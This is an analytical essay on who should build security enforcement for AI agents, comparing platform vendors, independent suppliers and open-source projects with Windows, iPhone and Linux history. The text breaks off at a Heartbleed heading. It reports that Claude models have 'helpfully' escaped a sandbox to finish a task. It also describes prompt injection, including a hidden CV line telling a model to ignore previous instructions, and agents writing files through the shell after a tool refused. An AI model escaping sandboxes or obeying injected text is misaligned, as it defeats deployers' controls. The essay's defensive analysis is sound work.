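# Who should secure AI agents: platform vendors, independent suppliers or open-source projects

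## The parts of an AI agent and who can control them

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can also edit files, run programs, browse the web and send email. With coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, a developer describes a task, and the agent changes the code, runs it and tries again if something breaks. By default the agent runs with the developer's permissions, so a bad command from the agent can do as much damage as one from the developer.

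Something therefore has to check the agent's actions against a policy (the rules on which actions it may take, on what and for whom) and stop the ones that break it. The place where this happens is called an enforcement point. The platform vendor, the company that sells or hosts the agent or its main parts, can build one into the product. An independent company can sell one separately, or an open-source project can publish one for anybody to run. In each case, the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent on its own data and systems, depends on that enforcement point. People disagree about which arrangement is best, and much of the disagreement is about where in the agent a check can go.

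### One action, from request to effect

Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how Codex handles a request. If a developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, the request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that runs its loop, holds its context and passes on its tool calls. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the current folder and, at the end, the developer's request. It then sends the prompt to the model.

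The model returns text, either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a program, read data or use an outside service. Here the first tool call might be a shell command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model's next output might be a command that writes the diagram into the file. The project changes only when the operating system carries out the write. The loop repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and a single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

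Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides an AI agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, also separates the harness from the environment. The distinction matters here because the layers often come from different suppliers.

| Part | Usual supplier | What a check there can do |
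|---|---|---|
| Model | A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Make harmful tool calls less likely, through training |
| Harness | The model developer, another company or an open-source project | Inspect a tool call before passing it on |
| Tools | The harness maker or third parties | Refuse requests that the tool should not serve |
| Environment | The deployer, on an operating system or cloud from someone else | Limit which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach |

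A check in the harness can use the tool call and the conversation that led to it. But if the call starts a script, the harness may not be able to monitor what the script then does. The operating system handles every file the script opens, but has no information about why the user wanted the script run.

Security checks also have limits that a buyer could easily miss. Codex has a sandbox, an environment that limits what a process can reach, but Bolin states that it covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, have to enforce their own limits. The makers of these tools can be hard to identify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a 2026 study in which Ox Security, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, found a source owner for 70%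 of the MCP servers it examined, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. About 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code.

### Prompt injection

The loop is weakest where the harness appends a tool's output to the prompt, because the developer's request, the vendor's standing instructions and the contents of a stranger's web page all reach the model as text. Prompt injection occurs when the agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user.

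*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model can only write a score, the damage is one undeserved interview. If it can also send email and read the personnel files, the candidate can try to misuse those abilities too.

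Older software had a problem that looks much the same. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which tell the database engine which part of its input is data, so the engine never runs that part. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes a similar problem in telephone networks. Control signals once shared a channel with voices, so callers could whistle commands to the switch, until a redesign in the 1980s moved the signals to their own channel.

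No equivalent fix exists for language models. A model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, and at that level there is no difference between an instruction and a piece of data. Harnesses do add labels. Codex, for example, marks each part of a prompt with a role, and the system's instructions take priority over the user's. But the model only learns to follow that order in training, and no mechanism enforces it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection mostly has. His argument is about how current models work and doesn't prove that nobody can build a different kind.

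Training lowers the success rate of attacks, but a low rate is weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If a model refused 99 of every 100 injected instructions, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once. These figures are invented, and real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from the ones that fail. More training data isn't a sure remedy. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

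### Behavioural controls and hard limits

Training, written instructions and filters that flag suspicious text are behavioural controls, which change how likely the agent is to do something. A hard limit makes some actions impossible. If the sandbox has no route to the internet, an agent inside it can't send the personnel files to anyone, however persuasive the injected text is. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* separates behavioural from infrastructure controls on this basis, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes probabilistic from deterministic controls.

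Hard limits are useful even without the threat of prompt injection. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. These escapes also show that hard limits can fail, because a sandbox is only as secure as its implementation. Hard limits can also make an agent less useful. Blocking an email agent from sending email prevents one kind of theft but also stops the agent from doing half its job, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants classifiers alongside fixed limits.

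### The reference monitor

The standard test for a hard limit comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported an expert panel's findings to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that some of those users would be hostile and could write and run their own programs. This assumption fits an agent rather well, because an agent has legitimate access to the system and an attacker may supply some of what steers it.

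Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

1. It is always invoked.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The report applies these requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system was working on the program's behalf, for instance to read from a disk, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself is treated as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times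 already, so it was not safe from tampering.

The natural place for a monitor in an agent is between the tool call and its execution. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the procedure formally. Let s be the current state of whatever the policy concerns, and t the tool call the model has just produced. The monitor pauses the agent and computes the state the call would lead to, s′ = Δ(s, t). If the policy forbids s′, the monitor blocks the call, keeps s as the current state and tells the agent that the call was blocked, so that it can try another way. Otherwise the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state.

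The hardest of Anderson's requirements to meet is that the check is always invoked, because an agent can usually do the same thing in several ways. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and found that when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell. They tested particular versions with no user present to approve actions, and later releases may behave differently. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an experimental operating system for agents, first claimed that its checks covered all 123 paths from the agent to the system. The author withdrew the claim after a new measurement found 59 paths, of which the checks covered 43.

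*Stop Means Stop* (2026) assumes full coverage, which someone then has to ensure. Programmers can route all tool calls through one gate, but the guarantee then depends on their never forgetting to do so. The guarantee is stronger if the operating system intercepts the actions, or if the network is set up so that tools can reach only the gate. *AgentBouncer* (2026) works at this lower level, intercepting system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the core of the operating system, before they take effect. It can therefore stop one harmful step inside an otherwise harmless script. A check at a lower level depends less on the harness, so there is less need for the harness maker to supply it.

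A policy that exists only as text in the prompt isn't tamper-proof, because injected text arrives by the same route and can contradict it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that runs as a separate process, where the agent can't alter the rules. Settings files also need protection from tampering. In *AI Agent Security in 2026*, Dubrov describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let settings stored in a downloaded project override the user's right to approve actions. Developers who opened a stranger's project were in effect letting the stranger edit the policy.

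In a popular design, a second language model judges the first one's actions. This fits poorly with the requirement of smallness, because nobody can test such a judge completely. Li and colleagues also point out that the judge reads text the agent controls, so an attacker may be able to influence it too. *AgentBouncer* is a compromise that uses a fixed profile for the cases its designers foresaw and a language model for the rest.

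Even a monitor that met all three requirements could enforce only the policy it was given. An email to an unfamiliar address may be theft or ordinary business, depending on what the user intended. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only allow or block actions must therefore err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through, and proposes holding doubtful actions in a staging area to decide on later.

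### Four questions that the debate merges

Anderson's report already gives arguments for and against having the system's maker supply the monitor. It says security has to be designed in from the start because a system has little chance of being made secure later. That favours whoever makes the system. But the report also says the Air Force was reluctant to certify the operating system partly because outsiders had developed it, and warns that a manufacturer maintaining the software could add a hidden way around the controls.

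With agents, the argument tends to run four questions together:

1. Who writes the enforcement?
2. Where does it run?
3. Is its code open?
4. Who answers for it when it fails?

An answer to one doesn't settle the others, as products already on the market show:

- OpenAI writes Codex's controls and publishes the harness as open source.
- Lakera, a security company, sells its filter for prompt attacks as a closed, hosted service.
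- Amazon's cloud business lets customers apply its guardrails to any model, including models that it doesn't host, so a platform vendor in one deployment is an outside supplier in another.
- Claude Code offers hooks, places in the program where outside code can inspect or block an action, so the deployer can write a check that runs inside the vendor's product.
- NVIDIA publishes the code of NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for filtering what models read and write, and leaves it to developers to establish whether the filters suit their use.

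Dubrov describes the last four of these. The NeMo case is the easiest to overlook because anyone can read and fix the code, but users have nobody to hold accountable when it lets something through.

Advocates of built-in enforcement say the platform vendor knows the product best and can design the checks in from the start. Advocates of independent enforcement argue that a vendor should not be the only judge of its own product, and that a deployer with agents from several vendors needs one policy across all of them. NVIDIA, which makes enforcement software, wants a secure runtime underneath the harness to have final authority, whichever harness the deployer picks. Supporters of open infrastructure, meaning shared software and standards that anyone may inspect, run and change, would trust enforcement only if outsiders can examine and repair it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of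 AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility, in which developers, deployers, toolmakers and users each secure the layers they control.

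## Windows: security added after release, and a dispute over who supplies it

The dispute over whether security should be built into a platform or supplied independently is much older than AI agents. Since the 1990s it has centred on Windows. Microsoft was the platform vendor, and independent companies such as McAfee and Symantec sold security software. For a long time, these companies supplied most of the protection that Windows users had.

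### Weak defaults and an independent industry

Windows 95 came out in August 1995 as a system for one person at one machine. Any program the user started could read, change or delete any file on the disk. That was tolerable while most programs came on disks from a shop, but much less so once strangers could deliver code through a web browser or an email program. The I Love You worm of May 2000 was a script attached to an email. If the recipient opened it, the script overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in their address book in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Code Red, in July 2001, got in through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, without anyone having to open anything.

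Windows NT, Microsoft's sturdier line for businesses, did have access controls. But Ross Anderson observed in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that they were often irrelevant, because most applications ran with administrator privilege or needed dangerously powerful system services. (This Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, is not the one who wrote the 1972 report on the reference monitor.)

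Independent companies sold the missing protection. McAfee was founded in 1987 and Symantec's Norton AntiVirus came out in 1991, when viruses spread on floppy disks. The internet later gave both a far bigger market. An antivirus program compares files with signatures, which are short patterns from known malicious programs, and blocks any matches. To block a file before it runs, the program needs code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or start a program. Some vendors added their code by altering the kernel's system service table, which lists the routine that Windows runs for each kind of request. They replaced an entry with the address of their own routine, which inspected the request and then either refused it or passed it to the original routine. This let them enforce security rules inside Windows without needing Microsoft's permission.

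This is good evidence for independent enforcement, because outsiders protected Windows users for years when the platform vendor mostly didn't. But the protection reached only people who bought it and kept it up to date, and a signature can't match a virus nobody has seen yet.

### Why shipping first paid

Ross Anderson thinks a company in Microsoft's position had sound commercial reasons to ship weak defaults. He draws on network economics to explain why software markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. A product is worth more to each user the more other people use it, the first copy may cost millions while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to leave. Arriving early therefore matters more than arriving with a finished product. Anderson calls the resulting approach the "Microsoft philosophy" of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and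 considers it perfectly rational in such a market.

Developers matter even more than users in this race. People bought PCs rather than Macs because more software ran on PCs, and developers wrote for the PC because more people had one and it was easier to write for. Compulsory security would have made developers' work harder. If one platform requires developers to declare which files each program needs and its rival doesn't, some programs will appear only on the rival, and users will choose it to get them.

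It also matters who bears the loss when security fails. Anderson's example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Microsoft's position was closer to that of the British banks. When a worm struck, its customers lost files and working days, and Microsoft bore little of that loss.

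Customers don't fully correct for this by buying protection themselves. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's point that someone might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, a later paper, compares an insecure PC on the internet to a coal fire, whose smoke harms other people as well as its owner. This is an argument against leaving enforcement entirely to independent suppliers, since fewer people will buy even a good product than should have it.

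Getting it right by version 3 is also harder than it sounds. Anderson imagines a product with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which turns up on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug a year.

A defender with 10,000,000 hours finds about 10,000 bugs. That is 1% of the total, so there is about a 1% chance that they include the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from his inputs. The corrected figures strengthen his point.) If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs a hundred times the effort, which is still far less than the defender's.

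Anderson sees two better solutions. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Or the designers could make the security-critical part small enough to test completely, as the 1972 report recommended. He doubts that a platform vendor would do this, because a small core makes applications harder to write.

Anderson's essay gives a mechanism and examples, but doesn't show what anyone at Microsoft considered. CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* reports that Microsoft defended itself at the time by saying that popular software attracts attackers and that very tight security makes software harder to use. The second point is compatible with Anderson's argument, though he would add that the ease of use was partly for developers. The pattern continued after the 1990s. MCP, for example, got its authorisation rules about four months after its launch.

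### From the memo to Microsoft's own antivirus

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, sent all staff a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". He wrote that the company had made its products attractive by adding features and making the platform "richly extensible", as IT World Canada quotes him. He told staff that from now on, when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". Gates came close to admitting that Anderson had described the company correctly.

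In *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, Microsoft attributes the memo to attacks such as I Love You and Code Red. The memo also followed a meeting between Gates and Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he spent two hours in December 2001 explaining vulnerabilities to Gates and left him a copy of his book on writing secure code, which Gates read over the weekend. According to a slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the *New York Times*, 7,000 Microsoft programmers were to stop development for February 2002 and train in security.

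Outsiders were doubtful. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), an analyst said that Microsoft had habitually patched individual products without reconsidering the architecture that exposed them. Gates cited a change to Outlook that blocked email viruses as a good example. The Register replied that this simple change had taken "years of grinding public humiliation". Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging the company by its later actions.

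Windows XP went on sale in October 2001 with a firewall, which filters network connections, but it was off unless the user found it and turned it on. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread between Windows machines through a flaw for which Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier. Turning on XP's firewall would have blocked the worm's connections. Service Pack 2, a free update to XP, turned the firewall on by default in August 2004, two years and seven months after the memo. Microsoft also recompiled much of XP with checks against buffer overflows, a common class of memory bug. This was more or less the compiler remedy Anderson had suggested.

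Windows began to include full antivirus later still, with Windows 8 in 2012, seventeen years after Windows 95. Microsoft had bought an antispyware company, GIANT, in December 2004, and Packt's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint in Depth* traces how its product became Windows Defender. At first Defender dealt only with spyware, and users who wanted full antivirus had to download a separate program, Microsoft Security Essentials.

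Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, has since taken over much of what independent suppliers used to provide. Windows Latest's *Microsoft quietly reveals whether you need a third-party antivirus software* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Microsoft told users Defender is enough for most of them, but acknowledged that businesses may want central management and closer monitoring from another supplier. Microsoft has an interest in giving that advice, but a default does protect people who would never have bought antivirus software. Users can still choose another supplier. *The Windows Security App* (2026), from text/plain, explains that a rival product registers with Windows when it is installed, and Defender then turns off its real-time protection.

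### Vista and the European Commission

By 2006 the method outside security companies used to modify the kernel had become a problem, because attackers used it too. A rootkit, malicious software that conceals itself, can alter the same system service table so that Windows omits the rootkit's files from any list it produces. Microsoft included PatchGuard in the 64-bit edition of Windows Vista, then nearing release. PatchGuard checks the kernel's tables at intervals and halts the machine if it finds a change, with no exception for security products. Microsoft left it out of the 32-bit edition, mainly out of consideration for companies like McAfee that relied on the technique, according to Channel Insider's *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat*, an opinion column largely unsympathetic to those companies.

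Symantec lobbied the European Union, and McAfee joined it at the start of October. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reports their complaints that PatchGuard denied scanners a way to intercept file access and that Microsoft was withholding access to the Windows Security Center, the panel that shows users whether their machine is protected. The companies accused Microsoft of using its control of the kernel to lock out competitors. They had some reason for suspicion, since Microsoft had begun selling a consumer security subscription, Windows Live OneCare, that May.

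Microsoft had reason to settle because it risked a new showdown with European regulators less than three years after losing a landmark antitrust case, DW reported. On 13 October its general counsel, Brad Smith, announced changes to Vista. Rival products would be able to stop the Security Center from sending duplicate alerts, and new programming interfaces would give security companies information from the kernel, according to CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors*. Microsoft released the Security Center interface the following Monday. Information Security News warned that the kernel interfaces might take another year, and McAfee complained in a statement carried by CDRinfo that Microsoft was not cooperating as it claimed in public. Microsoft released the kernel interfaces with Vista's first service pack in 2008.

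Microsoft seems to have been right on the technical point. eWeek's *Microsoft Caves on Vista Security* reports that Symantec had proposed letting certified vendors install code that bypassed PatchGuard by a defined route. But attackers would have looked for that route too, and official interfaces let a product observe the kernel without rewriting it. Linux, the open-source kernel, had settled on official hooks for security code some years earlier.

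The vendors were also right to worry about Microsoft's control over security. Virus Bulletin's *Vista issues worry vendors* (2006) mentions warnings that giving Microsoft too much control over what counts as a security problem may itself be a security problem. A platform vendor can make a change that improves security but also disables its competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each effect influenced the decision. The independents kept a place in Windows largely because the European Commission was watching. Otherwise, their access would have depended on a company that had just started competing with them.

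### The CrowdStrike outage

Independent suppliers kept powerful access to Windows. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, which businesses install on their computers to detect intrusions, and part of Falcon runs as a driver in the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of new detection data. The file relied on a template with 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values, so the driver tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have accessed. This error would crash only the program itself in an ordinary application, but in a kernel driver it crashes Windows. Because Falcon starts early, many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

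CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing too soon to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) recounts a Microsoft note that put the number of affected Windows devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of the total. The damage was disproportionate because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Delta Air Lines, which claimed losses of about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike that October. CrowdStrike's lawyers had already argued that its contract capped its liability at a few million dollars.

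This failure shows the case against independent enforcement. Customers had given a second company the power to stop their computers, and that company sent an untested combination of code and data to all of them at once. But Microsoft's own kernel code could have failed in the same way, and a faulty Defender update could reach far more than 1% of machines. Having several suppliers limited the damage, though only by luck, and it didn't help an airline that had installed Falcon on all its computers.

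The outage also reopened the argument of 2006. A Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company could not close off Windows as Apple does its systems, because in 2009 it had agreed with the European Commission to give security companies the same access as its own products. The Commission answered that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements within competition law and had never raised the matter. But an obligation to treat rivals equally did not prevent Microsoft from moving all security products out of the kernel, provided that it moved Defender too.

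### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft then adopted roughly that plan. It met security companies in September 2024, and in June 2025 it announced a private preview of a new platform for companies including CrowdStrike, Bitdefender and ESET, Redmond Channel Partner (2025) reported. Their products would run in user mode, where ordinary applications run and a crash usually stays contained. Microsoft also required companies in its antivirus programme to release updates gradually, to one group of machines after another, and to watch for problems as they did so, according to SecurityWeek. That rule addresses the July failure more directly than the new platform does, and Microsoft could have introduced it years earlier.

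The Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. In the design that Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes, Windows notifies the security product when a program does something relevant, such as opening a file or starting another program. The product applies its own rules and can block the action through the platform. The outside company that makes the product therefore still writes the policy, but Microsoft now owns the mechanism that enforces it. Windows also has mechanisms to recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

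Few customers have the platform yet. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint are due to use it by the end of 2026. The other products on Microsoft's list, including CrowdStrike's Falcon, are due in the first half of 2027, and Microsoft lists its own Defender only as a preview in the first quarter of that year. If Defender kept its own privileged access for long, Symantec's old complaint about equal access would have force again.

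Not everyone has agreed to leave the kernel. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, and ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that there is no general ban on kernel drivers. One reason may be that the platform doesn't yet do everything the drivers do. Of the five kernel drivers Sophos has described in its Windows product, two intercept file and process activity and protect the product from tampering, and two others inspect network traffic. For the first release, Microsoft names files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager (which handles internal resources), but doesn't mention the network.

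Sophos includes its fifth driver because Windows requires a company to supply one that loads early in startup before its product can register as antivirus and switch Defender off. Techzine's *Microsoft is blocking legacy Windows drivers* reports that since April 2026 Windows has been moving to load only kernel drivers that have passed Microsoft's certification programme. Suppliers therefore depend on Microsoft either to approve their kernel drivers or to provide the interfaces they need to work outside the kernel.

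ilSoftware.it suspects that security companies will lose a good deal of independence this way. It also points out that a product in user mode can still hang or apply a wrong rule. The gain is that such a mistake should no longer stop the whole machine from starting. That seems worth having, but the price is that a gap in Microsoft's component becomes a gap in every product that relies on it alone.

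### Apple's App Store, where the controls came first

Windows might suggest that security always comes after the features. Apple's App Store shows otherwise. The iPhone went on sale in June 2007 and officially ran no programs from other companies, apart from web pages in its browser. In October Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, promised developers a way in and explained that it would take until February, because Apple wanted to open the phone and protect its users from malicious software at the same time. The store opened in July 2008 with about 500 apps and three controls in place:

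- **Code signing.** The phone ran only programs with a digital signature that traced back to Apple, and refused any that someone had altered since.
- **Review.** Apple's staff examined each app and each update before customers could download it.
- **Sandboxing.** Each app could reach its own files, and very little of anyone else's.

The iPhone is an imperfect example, because Apple also released its browser before securing it properly. Apple's own programs on the first iPhone ran with full privileges, and within weeks of its launch researchers had shown that a malicious web page could take over the phone. But Apple held back the riskier capability, running other developers' programs, for a year until the controls were ready.

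Apple could wait when Microsoft apparently couldn't, because it already had millions of iPhone owners whom developers wanted to reach, and Google's rival store for Android phones didn't open until October 2008. The controls were also good for Apple's business. Anderson's essay describes security mechanisms that lock customers in, such as the chips that let a printer recognise its maker's own toner. The App Store fits that description, since the signature that kept out malware also kept out every other shop. It is therefore a counterexample to his "always", but it is consistent with his economic argument, because a company has a motive to build security early when the same mechanism gives it control of the market.

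Much of the burden fell on developers, who paid $99 a year to take part and 30% of each sale, and had to wait for a review whose outcome they could not predict. Developers whose apps competed with Apple's fared worse. In September 2008 Apple rejected an app called Podcaster because it duplicated part of iTunes, its media program. Google Voice, a calling service, reached the store only in November 2010, more than a year after Google submitted it. In March 2024 the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion for preventing music apps from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. That month, EU law also began to require Apple to allow other app stores in the EU.

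The iPhone has almost no independent enforcement, because the sandbox that keeps a malicious app away from other apps' files also keeps an antivirus app away from them. Apple has not always welcomed outside scrutiny. In 2011 it expelled the researcher Charlie Miller from its developer programme after he got an app through review to demonstrate a flaw in code signing. Apple's review can also miss malicious code. In 2015 attackers circulated a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools in China, and infected apps from legitimate developers passed review and entered the store.

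Still, iPhone users never needed an antivirus industry like the one that grew up around Windows, and Microsoft is now borrowing from Apple's model. In February 2026 it announced a mode in which Windows will run only properly signed applications, services and drivers by default, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent* (2026). Users and administrators will still be able to approve exceptions, which Apple doesn't allow on the iPhone.

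## Linux kernel hooks, OpenSSL and Let's Encrypt: open security infrastructure before agents

Linux's developers had to decide how to handle outside security code in the kernel about five years before Microsoft did. Several groups wanted stricter rules than Linux enforced, and most had to alter the kernel to enforce them. No company owned Linux, but its founder, Linus Torvalds, had the final say over what went into the official kernel. He declined to choose between the groups and asked for hooks that all of them could use.

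### Why Linux didn't adopt a single security model

In 2001 Linux had little beyond discretionary access control, which lets a file's owner decide who may read or change it. A program runs with the permissions of the user who starts it, so a malicious document that takes over a PDF reader can also open that user's private keys. An AI agent that runs with a developer's permissions poses the same problem.

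The US National Security Agency (NSA) had built a stricter system, Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux). It labels processes and files, and refuses any access that the administrator's policy doesn't allow, even if the file's owner permits it. An administrator can use it to deny the PDF reader access to the keys. Other projects had their own security models. Most came as patches (changes to the kernel's source code), so users had to pick one, apply it and hope its makers would update it for new kernel versions.

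The NSA presented SELinux at a summit of kernel developers in 2001 and argued that the mainstream kernel needed to support this kind of access control. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, report that Torvalds appeared to agree but wanted a general framework so that he wouldn't have to choose among competing projects. *Linux Security Module Framework*, another paper from the same effort, adds that he lacked expertise in sophisticated security policy. Lack of expertise is a sensible reason for whoever controls a platform to leave policy to others.

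Torvalds set three conditions for the framework that became Linux Security Modules (LSM). Switching security models had to require only loading a different module. The framework had to be simple and efficient, and change the existing kernel as little as possible. It also had to let capabilities, an existing feature that splits the administrator's powers into separate permissions, run as an optional module.

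### How the kernel checks a file access

Suppose the PDF reader tries to open the file that holds the user's private key. With LSM, the request goes through these steps:

1. The reader makes a system call, giving the kernel the file's name.
2. The kernel finds the inode, its internal record of that file, and checks for ordinary errors.
3. The kernel applies the owner's permissions. If they forbid the access, the request fails here and the module never sees it.
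4. If they allow it, the kernel calls the hook, which passes the request to the security module.
5. The module looks at who is asking and for what, consults its policy and answers yes or no.
6. On a yes, the kernel opens the file. On a no, it returns an error to the reader.

Some earlier Linux security modules overwrote entries in the system call table, much as antivirus companies did on Windows. A check there looks up the file by name, and the kernel then looks the name up again. Between the two lookups, an attacker can make the name point to a different file, so the module approves one file and the kernel opens another. The LSM hook closes this gap because it runs after the kernel has found the file and just before the kernel uses it.

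Most of the hooks let a module deny access that the kernel would otherwise allow, but not grant access that the kernel has denied. Wright and colleagues chose this mainly to keep the changes small, since the kernel often rejects a request before it would reach a hook. They made an exception for capabilities, which exist to grant powers that a user wouldn't otherwise have. The restriction also limits the harm from a badly written policy, which might stop users' programs from working but generally can't give access to files that ordinary permissions protect.

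The framework is less good at combining policies from different suppliers. Two sound policies can conflict, and no general method exists for merging them. In the original design, the first module loaded therefore determined whether to call any others and how to use their results. A deployer who wanted rules from two suppliers needed modules designed to be combined.

### What the hooks cost

Wright and colleagues compared a standard kernel with one that included the hooks. Compiling the Linux kernel, a common test of everyday work, took at most 0.3% longer with the hooks. A web server handled about 5% to 7% fewer connections, a drop they attributed to the hooks in the kernel's packet filter. Without those hooks, the drop was 1% to 2%.

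They also timed individual operations. The text gives a worst case of 5.1%, for a call that waits for network activity, but the table contains larger figures. For instance, deleting a small file took 8% longer on the same machine. One memory operation went from 4 to 5 microseconds, though rounding could account for much of that difference.

The policy slowed the system more than the hooks did. With SELinux loaded, the web server handled 16% fewer connections than on the standard kernel, or about 21% fewer when the kernel used both of the machine's processors. These 2002 measurements are a poor guide to present speeds, but they show why separating the two appealed to kernel developers. Users who wanted strict control could accept the slowdown, and everyone else lost very little performance.

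### Missing and misplaced hooks

Linux Security Modules (LSM) divides the work between the platform and its suppliers. The kernel is responsible for calling the hook, and the module allows or denies the operation. If the kernel reaches a file by a route without a hook, even a perfect policy can't block the access. The 1972 report on the reference monitor requires that the check be "always invoked", and here only the platform can meet that requirement.

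At first nobody had thoroughly checked whether the kernel met it. Wright and colleagues acknowledged that they had booted and run their kernels but had not tested them systematically. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, observed that developers had put much effort into defining the hooks but little into verifying their placement.

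Zhang and colleagues examined the source code with a tool called CQUAL. They treated each kernel object as unchecked until it had passed through a hook, and marked the sensitive operations as accepting only checked objects. The tool then reported any path by which an unchecked object could reach one of those operations. It found several potential vulnerabilities, and the researchers showed that an attacker could exploit one of them, a race of the kind the design was supposed to prevent. When a program asked to lock a file it had open, the hook checked the file, but the kernel then looked it up again by its number. Between the check and the second lookup, the program could put a different file behind that number.

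A companion paper, *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002), concluded that hooks inside the kernel are safer and faster than intercepting system calls, but that their complete coverage is harder to verify. This is because system calls are listed in a single table, while hooks are scattered through the code, and any programmer who adds a new route to a file has to remember to add a hook.

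This is also some of the best evidence for open enforcement. The three researchers worked at IBM, which didn't own Linux, yet they could examine the platform's side of the arrangement without anyone's permission. Windows customers in 2002 had no comparable way to check Microsoft's kernel. Open code made the audit possible, but it happened because IBM employed people to do it.

Linux Security Modules (LSM) joined the official kernel in version 2.6, at the end of 2003. The University of Illinois' *MP 4*, a programming assignment from 2021, lists AppArmor and LoadPin among the modules the kernel had accepted by then. It also lists bpf, which lets outsiders attach small programs that the kernel checks before running. A newer module, Landlock, lets a program restrict itself, and some agent runtimes use it.

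Independent suppliers have less freedom than the original plan suggests. Since 2008 a security module has had to be compiled into the kernel, so its author must persuade either the kernel's maintainers or a company that distributes Linux to include it. Red Hat ships SELinux, Ubuntu ships AppArmor, and most users keep the default policy. For these users, a platform vendor builds in the enforcement, using a hook and a policy that come from open projects.

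### Heartbleed: code that everyone used and few people maintained

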